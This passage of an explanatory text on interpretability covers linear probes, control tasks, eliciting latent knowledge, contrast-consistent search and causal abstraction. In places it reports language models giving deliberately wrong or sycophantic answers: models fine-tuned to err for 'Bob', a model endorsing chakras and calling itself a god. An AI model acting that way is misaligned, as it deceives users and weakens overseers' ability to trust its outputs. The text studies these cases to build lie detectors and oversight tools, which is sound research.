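The experiment does show that equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal activations. The differences in activations may not matter much for reading out the digit, since new probes trained on 500 labelled examples per digit did almost equally well on both networks, with an average difference of 0.09 percentage points. It is unclear how much the order of learning contributed to the differences in activations, because Mutlu did not compare pairs that had learned the digits in the same order but differed in some small random way.

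### Recovering a model from its answers

Researchers who study human vision often use people's answers to choose among candidate models. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether this works when the right model is among the candidates. They used 20 vision models and a task in which people pick the odd one out of three photographs. They first fitted each model to 4.5 million human answers using a linear map on its activations. Then they used one model at a time to generate artificial answers, with about as much random variation as people show. They fitted all 20 models to these answers from scratch and checked whether the model that had generated them predicted new answers best.

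The right model won less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand answers (guessing would give 5 per cent), less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80 per cent of the time even with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, since one model in particular often won when another had produced the answers. Giving every model the same number of adjustable values did not help.

The main reason seems to be that fitting a flexible linear map can change a model's activations so much that they resemble another model's. The models that changed most were the hardest to recover. Some of this confusion is harmless if we have already decided to ignore linear differences, as Roeder and colleagues do, but these models were not linear copies of each other, and the researchers wanted to know which one had produced the answers. When Avitan and Golan used less flexible maps, they identified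 the right model more often, but the models predicted people's real answers less well.

The exact figures depend on the 20 models and on this task. With ten more models, the right one ranked first only about 70 per cent of the time, even with 4.2 million answers. Avitan and Golan suggest that choosing images on which the models disagree may help more than collecting more answers to random ones. Real studies of human vision face a further difficulty, because the human brain, which produced the answers, isn't one of the models being compared.

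## What reading a concept from activations shows

Researchers can seldom determine from a model's answers what happens inside it, so they also examine its activations directly. The most common tool is a *linear probe*, the simplest kind of classifier that reads a concept from activations. Suppose a probe detects from a driving system's activations whether there is a pedestrian in the picture. This doesn't establish that the system has the concept of a pedestrian, because developers check a probe on a finite set of labelled inputs, just as they check a model, and the probe may have learned a different concept that fits the same labels.

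### How a linear probe works

Suppose developers have 1,000 photographs, each labelled to show whether it contains a pedestrian. They run the driving system on every photograph and record the activations h₁ to h_d in one of its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

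P(pedestrian) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The driving system doesn't change. Researchers call the list of weights a *direction* in the space of possible activations, because the score rises as the activations move that way.

Developers then score the probe on photographs they held back. They can measure its accuracy, which is the share of photographs it classifies correctly, or its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen photograph with a pedestrian than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that always ranks the two photographs the wrong way round gives 0. Holding photographs back matters here too, because a probe on 8,192 activations can fit almost any labelling of 1,200 examples.

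Testing a probe on held-back examples from the same source doesn't show which concept it has learned. Suppose a network has one unit that is on for balls and another that is on for red objects, and the developers train a probe for "round" using only red balls and blue blocks. Both units are on for every ball in the data and off for every block, so a probe that reads either unit will score perfectly on the held-back examples. The usual training method gives the two units equal weight, so the probe gives a blue ball, which turns on only one of them, a probability of exactly one half of being round.

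Developers might draw three conclusions from a high score, and each needs different evidence. The weakest is that the activations carry information about the concept. Held-back accuracy supports this for inputs from the same source, but the finding is modest because the photograph carries the information too. A stronger conclusion is that the model uses the information. A probe can't establish this, as the toy network with the unused "round" unit showed. The usual test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Developers may also conclude that the direction they found represents the intended concept rather than something that occurs with it in the data. For that, they need a reason to think the probe couldn't have learned "red" instead.

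Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that work with probes between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations. They add that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

### Whether the probe did the work

A probe might also score well because it has itself learned the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or adjective. For comparison, they made a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adjective. ELMo could not have learned these labels,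 so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
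| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe is also nearly as accurate on random labels, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. In the last row, the layer that combines words into sentences had random weights, and the probe still reached 96.3 per cent. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can often predict the right label just by recognising the word.

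Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. This could mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better, or, as Hewitt and Liang suggest, that individual words are easier to recognise from it and the probe takes advantage of this.

Others have criticised the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. The best strategy is therefore memorisation, which makes the task a poor imitation of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its method, which prompts the language model itself to do the labelling, got 74.48 per cent of the random labels right. This made it the least selective method in the comparison,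 although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of training data or a complicated rule.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled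 among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main experiments beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

Each control of this kind rules out only one rival explanation. Training a probe on random labels can show that it is good at memorising, but it wouldn't reveal that a probe for "round" had learned "red" instead.

### Guarantees for neuron explanations

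Researchers can start with a neuron and look for the concept that best describes it, instead of starting with a concept and looking for it in the activations. They take a list of candidates, such as "dog" and "shiny blue feather", compare the neuron's activity with each candidate on a set of images, and choose the closest match. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what this comparison can guarantee. Their framework also covers directions found by linear probes.

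They bound the difference between how well a concept matches the neuron on the sampled images and how well it matches across the whole distribution. They assume that the list of concepts is finite and that the images are independent draws from that distribution. If the match is measured by accuracy, the bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, the formula for error rates in random tests. For one concept and n images, the chance that the measured and true accuracies differ by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With |C| concepts on the list, we allow each a chance of δ/|C| of misleading us, so the total chance is at most δ. Solving for ε gives

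ε = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, ε is 2.3 percentage points. With a million concepts, it rises only to 3.0. The concept that matches best on the sample is at most 2ε worse than the best one on the list, which is 4.6 points for 1,000 concepts.

This guarantee concerns the size of the match, and a neuron and a concept can match well by one measure and badly by another. Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron that is active on 5 per cent of images. When the concept is also present in 5 per cent of images and often coincides with the neuron's activity, the accuracy is 96.0 per cent. When the concept is present in only 0.1 per cent of images, the accuracy is still 95.1 per cent, because in most images the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive. Among images where the concept is present or the neuron is active, the two coincide on 43 per cent in the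 first case and 1.8 per cent in the second. This stricter measure is more informative, but it converges more slowly because only those images count towards the sample size.

To see how stable an explanation is, Yan and colleagues drew 100 new samples from their images, with repeats allowed, and identified the concept that best matched the neuron in each sample. They then collected the most frequent winners until these accounted for at least 95 of the samples. They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set includes the right concept. The proof also assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that it matches the neuron better than every other candidate by a fixed margin.

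Those assumptions limit what the neuron could represent. In the paper's opening example, researchers think a neuron in a chest X-ray model represents cloudy areas in the lungs, but it responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If nobody lists "hospital marking" as a candidate, the method can't find it. If it is listed but always appears with cloudy lungs, the two concepts match the neuron equally well, so there is no margin between them. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution of the images, so it wouldn't cover X-rays from a hospital with different markings.

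### Why truth is the hard case

Developers especially want to read truth from activations. A language model may state something false even though its activations contain the information needed to recognise it as false, and a probe for truth could detect this. But the probe would have to work where people can't check the answers themselves.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. It arises because developers can label only the examples they can judge. On those examples, what is true agrees with what a person would believe, so a probe that detects either one will fit every label.

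Suppose a model reviews company accounts and auditors label 5,000 sets of accounts as honest or fraudulent. One probe detects fraud, and the other detects whatever an auditor would call fraud. They will disagree about a fraud too clever for auditors to notice, but auditors can't label such a case correctly in the training data. More examples of the same kind won't help distinguish the probes, just as more levels with the coin at the right-hand end didn't help in CoinRun. If the auditors make mistakes, the probe that follows their beliefs will fit the labels better than the one that detects fraud.

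Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to find a property of truth that the probe can use without labels. The other is to train on labelled examples anyway and test which of the possible concepts probes tend to learn.

### Searching for truth without labels

The best-known method that avoids labels is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022). It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, exactly one of which is correct, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The method records the model's activations for both texts. It then subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from those for each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last.

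It then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + (min{p⁺, p⁻})²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give 0, the lowest possible value.

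CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across ten sets of questions and five models. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, averaged 67.2 per cent, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most of the models weren't affected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggests CCS can follow something other than the model's output.

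The method does not determine which end of its scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy for these results. This gap is minor because there are only two options. A more serious gap is the assumption that few features of a language model other than truth behave consistently in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the test perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

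[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + (min{h, 1 − h})² = 0 + 0

This probe gets the best possible score while outputting only whether the number of letters is even. A probe that outputs any of the 2^100 possible labelings of 100 questions gets the same score. A second theorem extends the result to probes that don't score perfectly.

The theorems show that such probes exist in principle. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes might not be linear and that training might not find them, so they tested what CCS learns in practice. They asked a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Several methods that don't use labels then scored 50 per cent on the reviews, no better than guessing. In many of the 50 runs of CCS, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights, the probe identified the added word with 100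 per cent accuracy.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. A probe that tracks her opinion passes the test because one text in each pair ends by calling the review positive and the other by calling it negative, so exactly one agrees with Alice, just as exactly one is true. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may not represent anybody's opinion and may detect only whether the same word appears twice.

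Probes trained with labels still worked well in these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the reviews. Methods trained without labels found whatever stood out most. CCS also made much the same predictions as a method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, which suggests that the consistency test contributes little.

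If only a few features behaved like truth, researchers could find them all and work out which is which. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many different people and groups believe, and all of these beliefs would be roughly consistent too. The examples with "Banana" and "Shed" are artificial, and a better method might avoid them. It is harder to see how a consistency test could distinguish the truth from the beliefs of a well-informed person, because that person also denies the opposite of whatever they assert.

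### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested how labelled probes behave when a model's output becomes untrustworthy. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 models. These models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high, so the intended response was to accept 24 + 13 = 47 and reject 24 + 13 = 37.

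The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice. Her answers are both correct and what the model will output, so a probe could learn either concept. On prompts with Bob, these come apart. To measure which one the probe followed, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that it recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

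All three terms are AUROCs for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained and tested on prompts with Alice. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method's AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three-quarters of the gap.

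The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, even though the truth could still be read there. Probes trained on the last layer with correct labels reached an AUROC on hard questions of 0.862 for Bob and 0.867 for Alice. The concept a probe learned therefore depended on the layer, and a developer who couldn't check Bob's answers would need another way to choose the layer. Mallen and colleagues suggest the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best probe on trusted examples. This rule is sensible, but they proposed it partly because they had seen that middle layers worked.

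CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap in the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions, and only 15 per cent when trained on all the questions. The supposed advantage of the method is that it can use questions nobody has labelled, but here those questions made it worse. (The paper also tries to detect Bob's prompts by their unusual activations, which is a different approach.)

These results are encouraging, because the labels did not require the probes to track the truth. But the experiment tested only whether the probes tracked "what is true" or "what the model will output", and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge also involves separating the truth from "what a person would believe". The researchers knew every right answer, even to the hard questions, so a competent person's beliefs would have matched the truth throughout. The errors were also simple, and a short period of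 training had added them to models that already had the relevant knowledge. A model that had learned to mislead people throughout its training might be organised differently.

### Whether truth probes carry over

If a probe detects a general concept of truth, it should work on topics and sentence types that were missing from its training data. Results have been mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and didn't work on each other's tasks. It concluded that language models have several incompatible ways of representing truth.

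Negation is a simple example. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements. From the fourth layer on, they were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they consistently rated true ones as false and false ones as true. A probe would behave like this if it detected whether words such as "Paris" and "France" go together and ignored the word "not". Probes in the middle layers handled negation well, but a test using only plain statements wouldn't have distinguished them from the earlier ones.

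More capable models seem to do better on this test. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on negated statements about six topics. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, worked on four for two somewhat stronger models, and worked on all six for the strongest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But nearly all of them failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One was sycophancy, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend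 to be dishonest, and a true statement counted as the lie because it was not what the user expected.

Whether a truth probe should pass the second test is debatable, because the labels are the reverse of literal truth. A probe that tracked literal truth would have scored close to 0. The probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectations, and the prompt alone was enough to make them fail.

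A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that a probe's failure to carry over doesn't prove that the model has no general truth direction. Training on one topic may have found a direction that mixes general and topic-specific features. They also found that the usual measure of similarity between two directions is misleading, because it gives equal weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Two probes can therefore look unrelated by that measure and still classify statements in much the same way. A corrected measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56 per cent for the usual one.

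This is a fair criticism of inferring separate concepts of truth from failed transfer. But like any probe, the joint probe is fitted only to the kinds of truth and lying that the researchers thought to include, and it had trouble with sycophancy until they added it to the training data. The model also doesn't seem to rely on the general direction, since pushing the activations along it made the answers slightly worse, while pushing along topic-specific directions improved them.

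### What happens during a conversation

A probe can also stop working within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 model to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, using basic questions about science and the model itself. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. After that, the probes rated false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual.

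One explanation is that the probes had learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the factual answer. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the training data, with the factual answers still labelled as factual. They also chose the layer based on how well the probes did on general questions after the longer conversations they planned to study, which gave the probes a good chance of success.

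The researchers then replayed a conversation in which the model describes itself as conscious, and another in which it endorses the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probes still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic they scored the non-factual answers as more factual. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell, from 77.8 per cent without the conversation to zero after it, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

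Adding opposite-day examples ruled out one wrong concept but left others that fitted the enlarged training set equally well, possibly including "what the character I am playing would say". In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's output flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, perhaps because a story doesn't give the model a part to play. Lampinen and colleagues think role play explains these results better than a real change in the model's beliefs. Either way, a lie detector built on such a probe would have classified the claims about chakras as honest.

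These results may not generalise far because they come from only a few conversations, most of them written by another model or taken from earlier work, though a conversation with Gemma itself gave similar results. The chakra conversation is the clearer case because questions about whether a model has experiences don't have agreed answers. The effect of model size is also hard to predict. The reversal was weaker in a medium-sized Gemma model and almost absent in a small one, so the stronger models, whose probes cope better with negation, may also have probes that a conversation can reverse more easily.

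Lampinen and colleagues recorded the activations while the model processed a "Yes" or "No" that they had supplied, so they couldn't tell whether the direction they found affects which answer the model gives.

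## What changing activations shows

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's answer by changing the activations along it while the model is running. If a direction in a driving system stands for "pedestrian", pushing the activations along it should make the car brake on an empty road. Such an intervention can give better evidence of an internal match than a probe. But researchers can try only finitely many interventions, and what the results mean depends on how the model stores information.

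### Moving a carry from one sum to another

Suppose a language model is good at two-digit addition and we suspect that it adds column by column and carries a one, as the pocket calculator was meant to. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, explain how to test this with two sums. The *base* is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry. The *source* is 18 + 11 = 29, which has none. The test then takes four steps:

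1. Run the model on 18 + 11 and record the activations that are supposed to hold the carry.
2. Run the model on 27 + 64 as far as the same layer.
3. Replace the activations that are supposed to hold the carry with the recorded ones, and leave the rest alone.
4. Let the model finish.

If those activations hold the carry, this procedure, called an *interchange intervention*, should make the model answer 81. The units digit is still 1, but the tens digit is now 2 + 6 with nothing carried. The prediction is specific because 81 is not the right answer to either sum. An intervention with no effect would leave the answer at 91, and one that copied everything about the source would change it to 29.

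Unlike a probe, an interchange intervention would show that the unused "round" unit in the earlier toy network has no effect. If the unit's value for a ball were replaced with its value for a block, the network's output would stay the same.

Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. This figure needs a baseline, because an intervention that did nothing would still score about 50 per cent. If the units digits are random, 45 per cent of sums have a carry, so in 50.5 per cent of random pairs either both sums have a carry or neither does. For those pairs, swapping the carry doesn't change the predicted answer.

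### When a network implements an algorithm

The theory behind these tests is *causal abstraction*, which defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes the workings of a complicated system. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from an alignment, which specifies the activations that correspond to each variable of the algorithm and how to translate their values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if, for every input x and every intervention I on the network,

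translation of (network on x, after I) = algorithm on translated x, after translated I

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how nearly this holds on the pairs researchers try.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue that the same theory covers many other methods, such as deleting parts of a network or steering its output. They add that people who study networks can measure and set every variable exactly, which gives them an advantage over people who study brains or the weather.

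The choice of alignment matters even in a tiny network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give an example that we can restate as a network for picking out red balls. Let "round" and "red" each be 1 or 0. The network has two internal activations,

h₁ = 0.94 · round − 0.34 · red

h₂ = 0.34 · round + 0.94 · red

and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The total is 1.88 for a red ball, 1.28 for a blue ball, 0.60 for a red block and 0 for a blue block, so every answer is right.

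Suppose we guess that h₁ holds "round" and h₂ holds "red". We take a red block as the base and replace its value of h₁ with the value from a red ball. If the guess is right, the network should now treat the block as a red ball and answer yes. But the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers no, so the guess is wrong. The network does represent both attributes separately, but as combinations of h₁ and h₂. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ is exactly "round", and 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁ is exactly "red". If we swap the first combination instead of h₁, the total is 1.88 and the network answers yes.

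Here, rotating the two activations by 20 degrees gives the right combinations. In a network with thousands of activations, nobody could find the right rotation by hand, so Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search*, which trains the alignment map. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and gradually adjusts a rotation until swapping chosen coordinates of the rotated activations produces the answers that the algorithm predicts.

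They applied it to a network that takes four items and decides whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. With one variable for whether each pair matches, the search found an alignment with 100 per cent accuracy. It did the same for a language model that had to decide whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But when they looked more closely at the variable for "implies", it separated into representations of the first word and the second. Replacing the representations of both words also replaces the relation between them, so the perfect score hadn't shown that the model had worked out the relation at that point. The variables in the matching task did not separate like this. A perfect score can therefore mean that a state represents the intended concept, or only that it contains the information needed to work the concept out.

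### Many explanations of one small network

A high score identifies how a network works only if incompatible explanations can't all get perfect scores. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list the explanations. Their first network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

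They began by looking for *circuits*, subsets of a network's units and connections. A circuit counted as perfect if it still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 perfect circuits in this one network.

They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. There can be so many because a unit's gate depends on which activations we count as "on". For example, a unit's activation might be 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes "or" if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", but "and" if we count only activations above 0.7. Each choice affects how we can read later units, so the possibilities multiply.

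Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "one or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tried two, and both fitted with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. Even after excluding redundant variants, they found 159 perfect mappings between the network and one of the two algorithms.

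Networks with wider hidden layers had more explanations. Between widths of two and five units, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true counts are higher, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

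There may be so many explanations partly because the network has far more units than its task needs. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. It is unclear what this implies for a language model, which does many more things but also has many more units. The researchers think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to show why.

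Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve it either, because several can tie for smallest, and the network may not use the smallest circuit that could produce the answer. Training often leaves a network with more than one way to get an answer.

A tester can also compare the circuits on more inputs. A circuit is *observationally faithful* over a set of inputs if it gives the same output as the whole network on all of them. XOR has only four ordinary inputs, but a tester can add noise to them or stretch them, for example by changing (0, 1) to (0, 10), and can compare the raw output scores instead of just the yes-or-no answers. These tests don't always identify a single best circuit. In one XOR network trained on noisy inputs, the two best circuits remained hard to separate on both noisy and stretched inputs. In another, trained almost without noise, one circuit agreed better with the network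 on noisy inputs and a different circuit agreed better on stretched ones. Training had hardly constrained how that network behaved away from the four ordinary inputs, so there was no obvious reason to trust one comparison over the other. A circuit can also be right on a noisy input that the whole network gets wrong, which counts against the circuit as an explanation of the network.

### Whether different circuits work differently

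Having many circuits is less of a problem if they all do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in five language models from the Pythia family. The task was to copy from a sequence. If the text contains A B C D and later A B C, the model should continue with D. The researchers divided Pythia's vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed sample as a control. They found circuits with a program that repeatedly removes the connections that matter least. Three runs for each of these five conditions in each model produced 75 circuits.

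The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. These differences do not seem to reflect different ways of copying rare and common words. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band also helped with the other bands, and in every model except the smallest, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between bands also worked. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*. The differences seem to arise because the search has to select from redundant connections and can easily select different ones.

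The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy from the text when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. In six networks where direct tests had confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, the same procedure found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. But the tests could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and they would have missed specialisation inside a single component.

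How researchers test a circuit also affects its measured accuracy. A common method keeps all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. In this study, that method raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

Finding a single circuit can mislead in the opposite way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks that a model handles differently and searched for one circuit that covered both. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to say what box D contains. They scored a circuit by

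faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (whole model − empty circuit)

where each term measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. A circuit that performs like the whole model scores 1, and one that performs no better than an empty circuit scores 0.

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
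| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture was largely a combination of two circuits, one for addition and one for entity binding. Of its connections, 15 per cent appeared only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 28 per cent in both. Its scores don't show this, and it looks like one mechanism that does both jobs.

This can happen within a single task too. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing things like the grammar or the number of people in a sentence, then compared 136 pairs of circuits from different variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. For example, one circuit for entity binding scored 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the list but 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

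These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed only how common the words were. Rai and colleagues also included a copying task, and all nine of its pairs worked in both directions. Some of the failures they found may be less serious than they look, because a circuit that keeps only 5 per cent of the model's connections may leave out some that another variant needs, even if the model handles both variants in broadly the same way.

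A faithful circuit for "pedestrian" might therefore combine one mechanism for people at crosswalks with another for people elsewhere. The circuit would work on both kinds of photograph, but that wouldn't show that the model has one concept covering both, and a third kind of photograph might trigger neither mechanism. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections seem to matter for each, then looking for a separate circuit in each group.

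### Alignment maps that fit anything

The alignment maps in distributed alignment search are usually rotations, but causal abstraction doesn't require this. A map can be any function that translates activations into new variables and back without losing information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no further restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm, given five assumptions:

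- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The carry example illustrates the idea behind the theorem. Swapping the carry creates a combination of variables, partly from 18 + 11 and partly from 27 + 64, that the network may never otherwise produce. An unrestricted map can translate that combination back into any activations, including ones that make the network answer 81. It can do the same for every other pair of sums. The map can therefore produce the right answer for every intervention however the network adds, so its success is not evidence of how the network adds. This only requires the network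 to keep the inputs distinct, so that the map can use the activations to identify the sums.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be found in practice by training them on Pythia models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. Using flexible maps that were themselves neural networks, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on models whose weights were still random. Those models had not learned any English or the algorithm, so the ability must have come from the map.

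In the matching task with four items, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network held the variables. This difference vanished with more flexible maps.

One response is to allow only simple maps. In the experiment with names, rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough. This suggests that the complexity of the map is informative, even though its accuracy alone isn't. But allowing only rotations assumes that models store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't. Researchers will miss concepts the model has if the limit is too strict, and find concepts it lacks if the limit is too loose. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because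 they know of no principled way to choose between these risks. Researchers who use probes face the same choice, and a random network can serve as a check on maps, as a control task does for probes. If a kind of map scores 100 per cent on random weights, the same score on the trained model is no evidence that the model learned the algorithm.

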